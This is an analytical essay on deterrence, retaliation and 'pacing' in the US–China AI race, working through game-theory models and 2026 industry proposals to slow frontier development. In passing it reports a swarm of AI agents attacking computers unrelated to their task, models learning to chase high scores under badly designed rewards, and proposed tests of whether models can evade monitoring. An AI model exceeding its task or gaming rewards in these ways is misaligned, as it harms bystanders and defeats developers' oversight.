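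Destroying a rival's retaliatory forces would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 separate targets, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 37%. With Tan's formula and the earlier costs, that gives a threshold of roughly 175. This assumes the attacker knows the 99% figure is right, and Fearon can't see how even AGI could estimate the odds reliably without a test.

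Stopping every weapon looks harder still. The weaker state could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or small bombs smuggled into the other country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, a state might move them to large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't go. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

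Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection the threat of retaliation gives. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, and before it had nuclear weapons it would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim government give up its nuclear programme. Fearon expects the wealth that AGI might bring to be just as hard to turn into power over a nuclear-armed state.

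He compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A follower that feared for its survival might well accept more risk than a leader that wanted only to extend its lead.

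If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower would keep its territory and its government, whereas Tan assumes it would be left with nothing. But nuclear threats are believable only over vital interests. A leader would have good reason to doubt that China would start a nuclear war because an American company had switched on a new model, or that the United States would start one over a piece of malware. Nuclear weapons could protect the follower from the worst result of losing the race, but they would not give it a usable way to punish most of what the leader might do before then.

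### Whether AI could take that protection away

Rendall and colleagues collect the opposing fears. AI might learn to locate submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. A state might also enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its networks. They compare people who say superintelligence couldn't do such things to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

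The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show how likely any of this is. Fearon objects that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we cannot discuss policy at all. He admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's commanders. He takes cyberattacks on command systems more seriously, but thinks the damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government.

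AI could also weaken a deterrent without destroying it. If it raised the chance of a successful first strike from 1% to 10%, the threshold for attacking would fall from 10,000 to 910, which is still a very large prize. On these figures, a government at peace would be foolish to attack.

For a government that expected an attack, waiting would no longer be worth zero. Suppose being struck first would mean a loss of 150. If the government sees a 50% chance of an attack, waiting has an expected loss of 75, and the prize needed to justify its own first strike drops from 910 to 160. Once it puts the chance above about 61%, it should strike even if there is no prize. Fearon thinks a planned, unprovoked first strike is unlikely and worries more about this kind of fear in a severe crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that the fear could make states quick to strike even if it were unfounded, which is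 also why Mueller puts so much weight on what leaders believe.

There is a little evidence about such beliefs. In 2023 the think tank CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the organisers told some players how advanced a fictional nuclear rival's AI was and did not tell the others. Early in the crisis, the two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and military steps, with no statistically significant difference. With so few players, the games could only have detected a large effect. Both fictional countries also had a second-strike capability, so the games can't show what players would do if they thought AI was about to remove it.

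### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) explained how two governments that would both prefer peace could still end up attacking. He asked whether small chances of attack could multiply as each side considered what the other feared. He gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, who can see this, has a reason to shoot first.

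Suppose two governments each stand to lose 10 if the other strikes first. A government that strikes first also loses something, because the victim retaliates. Each government knows the size of its own loss from retaliation, but knows only that the other's is between 1 and 6. A government that would lose 1 by striking first attacks if it thinks the chance of being hit is above 10%, and one that would lose 6 attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 60%.

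1. Each side begins with a 15% suspicion that the other is simply aggressive and will attack whatever happens.
2. Each then realises that a peaceful but nervous rival, one with a breaking point below 15%, would also attack out of fear. Adding these cases raises the estimate to about 24%.
3. At 24%, more kinds of peaceful government would attack, so the estimate rises to 38%, and by the same reasoning to 63%.
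4. That is above everyone's breaking point, so both sides should attack at once.

Neither government has learned anything new along the way, and both may be entirely peaceful.

Retaliation can stop this spiral of suspicion at the start. If better-hidden weapons reduced the payoff from striking first by 1, the breaking points would run from 20% to 70%. A suspicion of 15% would then be too low to make anyone attack, so the estimate would stay at 15%. But if the new weapons also did more harm in a first strike, raising the loss from being hit first from 10 to 20, the breaking points would run from 10% to 35%. The estimate would jump from 15% to 32% and then to 90%, and the two sides would reach the point of attack sooner than if neither had bought the weapons.

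By this reasoning, disarmament can make an attack more tempting. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) judges a limit on missiles by how many each side could expect to have left after a surprise attack. If one missile in ten would survive and a state needs ten to retaliate, it must start with 100. A treaty that cut it to 50 without improving the odds of survival would leave it with only five after an attack, too few to retaliate. In an AI rivalry, a limit on computing might have the same effect if it left a country with two large sites, both easy to hit.

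### When one side is much stronger

Schelling's two governments are equally strong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, extend the analysis to unequal ones. They distinguish predatory attacks, made for gain against a rival expected to stay peaceful, from preemptive attacks, made out of fear. If both sides see the situation the same way, more weapons always help to keep the peace. If they have different information, so that neither can be sure what the other will do, more weapons can make peace easier or harder to keep, depending on how many there already are. In this second case, unequal military strength can help to keep the peace.

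The second case is closer to AI, where each side knows much more about its own unreleased models and cyber tools than its rival does. Inequality could help in this case. Suppose two equal states would each lose 10 if hit first and 4 if they struck first, so both have a breaking point of 40%. If one were much stronger, it might lose only 4 if hit first and 2 if it struck first, which raises its breaking point to 50%. The weaker state would still lose 10 if hit first, but it would lose 8 if it struck first because the leader's retaliation would be so severe. Its breaking point is therefore 80%. Both states would tolerate a higher risk of attack before striking first than the two equal states would, because the leader would lose less in an attack and the follower would gain less by striking first.

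But a leader with little to fear may attack for gain. Suppose attacking would gain it 3 and the follower's response would lose it 2. The leader comes out ahead by 1, so it attacks even if the follower meant it no harm. The follower could deter this by acquiring weapons that raised the leader's loss to 5, leaving the leader with a net loss of 2 if it struck first. But if the same weapons raised the leader's loss from being hit first to 8, its breaking point would be only 25%. The weapons would then make the follower safer in ordinary times but less safe in a crisis.

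Better defences have a similar drawback, because a leader that hardens its networks against surprise attack also protects itself from retaliation it might deserve. The least alarming way for a follower to deter a leader is to have means of retaliation that survive an attack but would be of little use for starting one. A slow response through trade, such as China's minerals controls, meets these conditions better than hidden access to the leader's data centres, which the leader would want to close off as soon as it suspected it.

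### Small attacks and unknown attackers

Most hostile acts against an AI project would probably fall well short of war, and threats of punishment work least well against such acts. In a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. A government can *protect and preempt*, by guarding its AI projects or weakening the rival's ability to attack them. It can *threaten and respond*, by promising to punish an attack. Or it can *reassure and reward*, by making peace more attractive to the rival than attacking.

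Threatening to retaliate looks cheaper than protecting against an attack. Protection costs money from the start and attackers can look for whatever remains unguarded, while a threat costs little unless someone attacks anyway. But the attacker has to believe the threat, and an unequal rivalry makes it less believable in several ways.

Retaliation in kind may not hurt a follower enough to deter it. Suppose a follower's sabotage does 10 units of damage to the leader, and the leader responds with the same kind of sabotage. The follower's AI industry is smaller, so it loses only 4 units. The follower has narrowed the gap and may consider the exchange worthwhile. Mueller compares it to giving up a rook to take a queen. To deter such a follower, the leader has to threaten something outside AI, such as the follower's trade or armed forces, and the follower may doubt that the leader would go so far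 over a ruined training run.

Stating a red line in advance can make the threat more believable, but it also shows the attacker how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. The extreme remedy is to automate the response so that nobody can back down. This would make the threat very believable, but it would also leave no one to notice a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

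Retaliation also depends on *attribution*, establishing who carried out an attack. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a cyberattack, a bribed engineer or a fire at a power station would be harder to trace. Some sabotage might pass for an ordinary technical failure.

Suppose a follower expects to gain 5 from an act of sabotage. The leader has an 80% chance of realising that it was sabotage and a 50% chance of then identifying the culprit. If it does, it has a 50% chance of carrying out its threat. Together, these give a 20% chance of retaliation, so the threatened harm would have to exceed 25 to deter the attack. But a response that large would be far out of proportion to the sabotage, and the follower might think the leader had only a 20% chance of carrying it out. The chance of retaliation then falls to 8% and the expected loss to 2, which is less than the gain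 of 5, so the sabotage goes ahead.

A smaller threat can deter more if the leader is better at identifying the attacker. If the leader could identify the culprit 90% of the time, and threatened harm of 10 that it would inflict in 80% of cases, the attacker's expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or about 5.8. That is enough to deter the attack with less than half the threatened harm. Mueller considers the ability to attribute attacks desirable without qualification, because it strengthens deterrence and threatens only those who attack.

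Identifying the attacker correctly also protects countries that had no part in the attack. A third country that wanted the United States and China to fight could attack one of them with tools made in the other, such as the open-source Chinese tool that someone used against South Korea's banks. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which different groups played four times, participants had to advise the president on how to respond to a massive cyberattack while the government was still trying to identify the attacker. A government in that position can retaliate against the wrong country, or wait for proof and make its threats look empty.

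Mueller suggests that attacks small enough to hide may also be too small to achieve much. This is probably true of a single incident. But when the lead is about six months, several incidents that each delay the leader by a few weeks could use up much of it, and none of them might seem worth a serious response.

### Sabotage as the expected outcome

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models what happens when neither the United States nor China can effectively deter the other's sabotage. The two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but a single round of the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do. Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes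 the rivalry less stable.

The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting the victim of one round retaliate in the next. The threat of retaliation works less well if a breakthrough might leave the victim unable to respond, which would especially worry a follower.

A believable threat to retaliate can make peace stable, as a simple example shows. Suppose each side gets 3 if both leave the other alone and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by committing sabotage whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Now suppose that a lone saboteur faces retaliation that lowers its payoff by 2. If the chance of retaliation is above 50%, sabotaging a peaceful rival yields less than 3 on average, so leaving the rival alone is better. But a side that expects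 sabotage still does better by committing it too. The game now has two stable outcomes, peace and mutual sabotage, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, applies the distinction to nuclear weapons. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma, but using them under mutual assured destruction is a stag hunt. A threat of retaliation can therefore make peace possible between rivals that would otherwise be sure to attack each other, but it can't make either trust the other to keep the peace. Schelling's reasoning shows how quickly that trust can fail.

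Root also finds that shared dangers from AI, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation as they accumulate. Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shared catastrophe. The difference probably depends on whether one side can expect the other to match its restraint, since in Tan's race the rival deploys regardless.

Threatening to retaliate against open, large-scale attacks very likely makes the rivalry between the United States and China safer, because both have nuclear forces that would be extremely hard to destroy and neither could hide its part in such an attack. The threat is much weaker against covert sabotage, and trying to strengthen it with harsher penalties or exposed cyber weapons could make a crisis worse.

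| Condition | Effect when it holds | Effect when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible attack | The attacker must expect a response | Sabotage can pass for an accident, so the threat deters little |
| Known attacker | Punishment falls on the right state | The attacker escapes, or an innocent state is drawn into the conflict |
| Surviving means of reply | Neither side needs to strike first | Each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis |
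| Proportionate threat | The attacker believes it | Small attacks continue, or a minor one leads to a major war |

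## Threatening to speed up if a rival does

A developer can also retaliate without attacking anyone, by speeding up its own work. Suppose two companies each slow down so that safety research can catch up (developers call this *pacing*), and each warns that it will return to full speed if the other cheats. The punishment for cheating is a race, which brings back the danger both companies were trying to avoid and makes it harder for the cheater to extend its lead. This is the main form of retaliation open to companies, because they can't lawfully sabotage each other's data centres but any of them can train its next model sooner.

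### Two equal countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple version for two countries. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them will get AGI first, which is worth *A* to the winner and *B* to the other. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

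(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, so that the left side is 2.

| What happens | Payoff to a country if *c* is 1 | Payoff if *c* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 each instead of 6, a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, neither gains by accelerating first, so restraint is stable as long as each expects it of the other. In both cases, a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does and does better by accelerating too, which makes its threat to speed up easy to believe.

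The threat has no effect if the countries choose only once. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with both accelerating permanently after either one cheats. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. Suppose *c* is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A cheater accelerates alone for only one round, so its expected advantage is 10% of 2, or 0.2, and it loses 1. Cheating yields 5.2 and restraint yields 6, so restraint is stable even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of AGI arriving before the rival could respond were above 50%, cheating would yield more than restraint.

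Companies also earn money from better models before anyone reaches AGI. If the cheater made an extra profit of 1 in any round that ended without AGI, cheating would yield 6.1 and the deal would fail.

Assuming equal players leaves out the difference between leaders and followers. Suppose that at equal speeds the leader has an 80% chance of being first and the follower has 20%. Accelerating alone would raise the leader's chance to 90%, or the follower's to 50%. The increase is worth 0.8 to the leader and 2.4 to the follower, so if *c* is 1, only the follower has a reason to cheat in a single round. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might also value first place differently or disagree about the danger.

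### Racing a safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh published a more detailed model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, shortly after several heads of AI companies called for pacing. They ask whether companies interested only in profit could slow down without government help.

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. The *safety threshold* is the highest capability that poses no danger, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and public institutions improve. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a *hazard*, roughly the yearly chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may rise as that firm gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause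 because the dangerous models still exist.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the cooperative strategy, a follower always races until it catches up. Slowing down would not reduce the danger, which depends only on the leader's capability, and would give the leader less reason to wait. The leader may race some distance past the safety threshold, since exceeding it slightly may add little danger, and then pause while the follower and the threshold catch up. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they advance at speed *g*. If the safety threshold starts too far behind the leader, the leader never stops racing.

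### When slowing down pays

Suppose that two tied firms are exactly at the safety threshold and that the hazard above it is constant. Let *g* be 0.5, *α* 0.6 and *β* 0.4, with time measured in years. If both race, their profits grow by *α* − *β*, or 20% a year. If both pace, they grow half as fast. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth but exposes both firms to the hazard, so pacing pays both of them more when

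hazard > (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) = 10% a year

For example, if the firms discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard is 15%, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current yearly profits. Racing is worth only 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2) = 4 times.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but they may not reach it. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions.

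| Hazard | Cut-offs in this example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Below 10% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 10% to 30% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Above 30% | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower cut-off is the hazard above which pacing has a higher payoff than racing. A firm can always get at least the racing payoff by racing, so it won't accept a deal worth less. The upper cut-off is the hazard above which a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. Holding back to the safety threshold for a while lets the leader avoid the hazard but gives up half of its 60% profit growth, so it is worth doing only if the hazard is above 30%. Between the two cut-offs, at hazards of 10% to 30%, two firms can therefore be stuck in a race that both would like to stop.

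In this middle region, the threat to speed up can keep both firms pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger works if and only if both firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too. A government's threat of sabotage is harder to believe, since carrying it out could start a war. Tan's contrary result depended on assuming that the rival would go ahead whatever the other side did.

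Pacing is harder to start once both firms are above the safety threshold, because they lose growth during the pause and are still in danger. With a hazard of 15% and the other figures above, tied firms would wait for safety to catch up only if it took less than about a year. Otherwise, both would earn more by continuing to race. A company that puts off pacing until the danger is obvious may therefore have waited too long.

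If faster safety research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs would fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%. Firms would then agree to pace at a lower level of danger, because they would give up less growth.

The largest practical problem is that nobody knows the hazard or the threshold. A company that estimates the hazard at 5% will race against one that estimates it at 15%, and each will think the other irrational. The model also has only two firms. A third that raced ahead would raise the danger for everyone, and the other two would gain little safety from their restraint. On the other hand, the firms in the model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Owners who also cared about the harm to others would pace at lower hazards.

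### Models that rivals cannot see

A firm can cheat for longer if it keeps its best models private. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer releases it. If one firm races while its rival paces, it builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times that delay before the rival can respond. With *g* at 0.5 and a delay of one year, the lead equals six months of work at full speed. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits from it until a disaster happens.

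For the same example, their formula gives the longest delay at which cheating still doesn't pay.

| Hazard | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 11% | 3 months |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | About 15 months |

According to Anthropic's December figures, its best internal model was three to four months of progress ahead of its best public one. Secrecy on that scale would break a deal if the hazard were 11%, but not if it were 15%. Openness therefore matters most when the companies gain only slightly from pacing instead of racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could remove much of the delay in disclosure by reporting on internal models before release.

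### Which side is harder to persuade

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a leader and a follower that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Their model has five quantities:

- Δ is the size of the leader's advantage in capability.
- *σ* is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
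- *s* is the chance that a state that races and wins keeps control of its AI. They set it at 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−Δ/*σ*))

A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if *C* is at least

*W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *R* − 1

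Here *R* is the rival's chance of winning at equal speeds, which is 1 − *P* for the leader and *P* for the follower.

Suppose *W* is 1 and Δ and *σ* are both 0.1. The leader then has a 73% chance of winning at equal speeds. It should join a pause if *C* is at least 0.39, but the follower should join only if *C* is at least 2.79. A follower that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good should keep racing, even though the leader would prefer to pause. Racing against a paused rival raises the follower's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, but raises the leader's only from 73% to 92%.

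Pausing alone requires a greater fear of catastrophe. If the other side is racing, the leader should pause only if *C* is at least 4.3, and the follower only if *C* is at least 13.4. So if both put *C* at 2, both race. If the lead is twice as large and both still put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

Each state chooses only once in this model, so neither can retaliate. Retaliation would change the follower's decision. Suppose the leader would notice at once if the follower sped up, and would speed up too. The follower's chance of winning would then stay at 27%, but there would be a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the follower should pause however low it puts *C*. A threat to speed up could therefore persuade even a follower that is not very afraid of AI to pause, provided the leader can see what the follower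 is doing and respond quickly.

The exact thresholds deserve little weight. The 15% risk is a rough figure based on expert surveys, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But the follower is harder to persuade whatever the size of the lead, because *P* is always above one half. The size of the prize also matters. If *W* were 0.5, the follower's threshold would fall from 2.79 to 0.89.

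### The calls for pacing in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with China. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

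Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Models of unequal developers predict that the leader would ask, since it gives up least by pausing, but this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. The support from his rivals is more surprising. OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so it had nearly as much to gain from a joint slowdown. SpaceXAI was further behind, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a company in that position would praise pacing but keep racing until it caught up.

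Some companies did slow down, but not by much. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In late November Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Both companies presented these delays as safety measures, and neither delay depended on what the other company did. The delays show that a leading company can tolerate losing a few weeks, but they aren't evidence of whether a threat to speed up would deter its rivals from doing so.

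Amodei's clearest condition for slowing down is that it should not let China overtake the United States and its allies, a view reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly for the same reason. This amounts to a threat to speed up if China gets too close, though he has not said how close that is.

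Neither government welcomed the idea. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's answer suggests he believes the winner takes everything, which corresponds to *W* = 1, where a pause is hardest to reach.

Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. The New Indian Express objects that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formula supports this objection, since doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the follower's threshold from 2.79 to 3.56. But the same doubling also lowers the follower's chance of overtaking a paused leader from 62% to 38%, and at a lead of 0.5 the chance is 3%. Export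 controls could therefore make it safer for the United States to pause while making China less willing to do the same.

China's reliance on American work also gives the United States some room to slow down. If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too, whatever their government wanted.

### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

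A company can't punish cheating unless both sides know the limit. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Developers would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Their proposal resembles the cooperative strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms wait for the safety threshold before moving on.

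OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the limits partly by pretraining loss, for which OpenAI had published its own figures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wanted developers to hold back until they could monitor AI behaviour better, for example by replacing today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not name a first limit or a date. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief replied that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies use different training data and divide text into different units, so two equally capable models can get different scores.

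Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered on December 4 that a company could obey such a limit and still race. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130 and 140. In both pairs, the later model scored higher because of reinforcement learning.

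Kaplan also thinks the limit could make AI less safe because developers would rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its developers want. He would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

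His evidence against using loss alone is strong, but a mixture of measures would give companies more to argue about, because one could show cheating while another did not. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too unreliable to settle such an argument. The New Indian Express raises a related problem with Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares the limit to Cold War missile treaties, but satellites could count missiles and can't see what a data centre is computing.

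Under a grim trigger, a single mistake would end restraint permanently. Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter that one company wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. Even if both are honest, the deal has about a one-in-three chance of collapsing within two years. Racing for a few months and then offering to slow down again would be a better response to doubtful evidence, though it would also punish real cheating less severely.

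Evaluators inside the companies could reduce these mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give them the same access as employees. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have fallen short of that promise because they want to protect their intellectual property. Rivals may also doubt the evaluators' independence. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A competitor deciding whether to stay slow would have more reason to trust an evaluator whose income did not depend on Anthropic.

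### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit output, and a deal to delay better models could look like one of them. Amodei asked for antitrust waivers for this reason. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to start on common safety standards, The Indian Express reports. On September 18, days after the two men spoke out, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press.

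The threat to speed up makes the antitrust problem worse, because companies that fix prices often keep each other in line with a similar grim trigger, the threat of a price war. In principle, pacing doesn't require an agreement, since each company could slow down on its own and watch the other. American courts generally allow competitors to behave alike if they have not agreed to. But when both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, each company needs some reason to expect the other to hold back. Talking to each other is the obvious way to create that expectation, and it also exposes them to a lawsuit.

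The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel in any case, because strict rules would favour companies that are already large. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that one way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is to ask whether the firms would want to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe. They assume that both firms earn more by advancing together, so neither would want to slow down without a danger. Both would want to if competition were so fierce that advancing together reduced their profits (*β* larger than *α*). The model also leaves out the cost of training and research, which runs to billions of dollars. Real companies could therefore save a great deal by slowing down together, so regulators have good reason to ask whether a proposed delay is longer than the safety work requires.

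A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of each other. It would also cover American developers that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace. But American law can't stop a Chinese developer from racing at home, so the US government would still need either an agreement with the Chinese government or a believable threat to speed up again.

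## Reassurance, sharing and resilience as alternatives to threats

A leader can also try to make the follower less afraid, which Mueller calls "reassure and reward". In an earlier example, a follower stood to lose 100 if its rival made a breakthrough and 10 if it attacked first, so it attacked once it put the chance of a breakthrough above 10%. The follower fears domination, so the leader can lower the perceived danger by making its restraint believable, or lower the loss by promising the follower a share of the benefits. The leader can also protect its AI projects so well that an attack would achieve little, whatever the follower believes.

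### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide such an advantage, but a rival that expected the United States to gain one might still attack.

A leader loses nothing by simply promising restraint, so one that planned to dominate everyone would make the same promise. Patell and Guest consider four ways to attach a downside to the promise.

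*Tying hands* means arranging to face a penalty later if one breaks the promise. For example, the president could vow publicly to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face at home and abroad by breaking that vow. *Sunk costs* are those a state pays immediately, whatever it does afterwards, such as funding for a large research programme to make AI models respect sovereignty. *Installment costs* are those it pays in the future, whatever it does, such as the salaries that keep the programme running. *Reducible costs* are those it incurs at the start but recovers if it keeps its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

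### The signalling game

An appendix to the paper models the problem as a game between a leader that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and a follower that might attack first. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive.

1. The leader chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. The follower sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack starts a war that hurts both sides and ends the game.
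3. If there is no attack, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to dominate the follower.

Unlike a restrained leader, an aggressive one gains from dominating the follower, and the follower loses more from domination than from war. For example, war might reduce each side's payoff by 10, domination might be worth 50 to an aggressive leader, and the signal might reduce the sender's payoff by 60.

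| Type of signal | Aggressive leader's payoff if it dominates | Its payoff if it holds back | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| Sunk costs | −10 | −60 | Dominates |
| Installment costs | −10 | −60 | Dominates |
| Reducible costs | −10 | 0 | Holds back |

Sunk and installment costs fail as reassurance because the leader bears them whatever it does at the end, so they don't change what it wants to do then. They also don't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would accept a cost of at most 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The restrained leader would therefore refuse any cost that the aggressive one would refuse.

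Tying-hands and reducible-cost signals work once the penalty is at least 50. Both types of leader then send the signal and hold back, so the follower doesn't need to know which type it is facing, and it never learns.

A signal separates the two types in one case. An aggressive leader might be so worried about the follower catching up that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty were also at least 60, it would refuse to send the signal. The follower would then know from the refusal that the leader was aggressive and would attack, so better information would lead to war.

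### Power shifts and changing intentions

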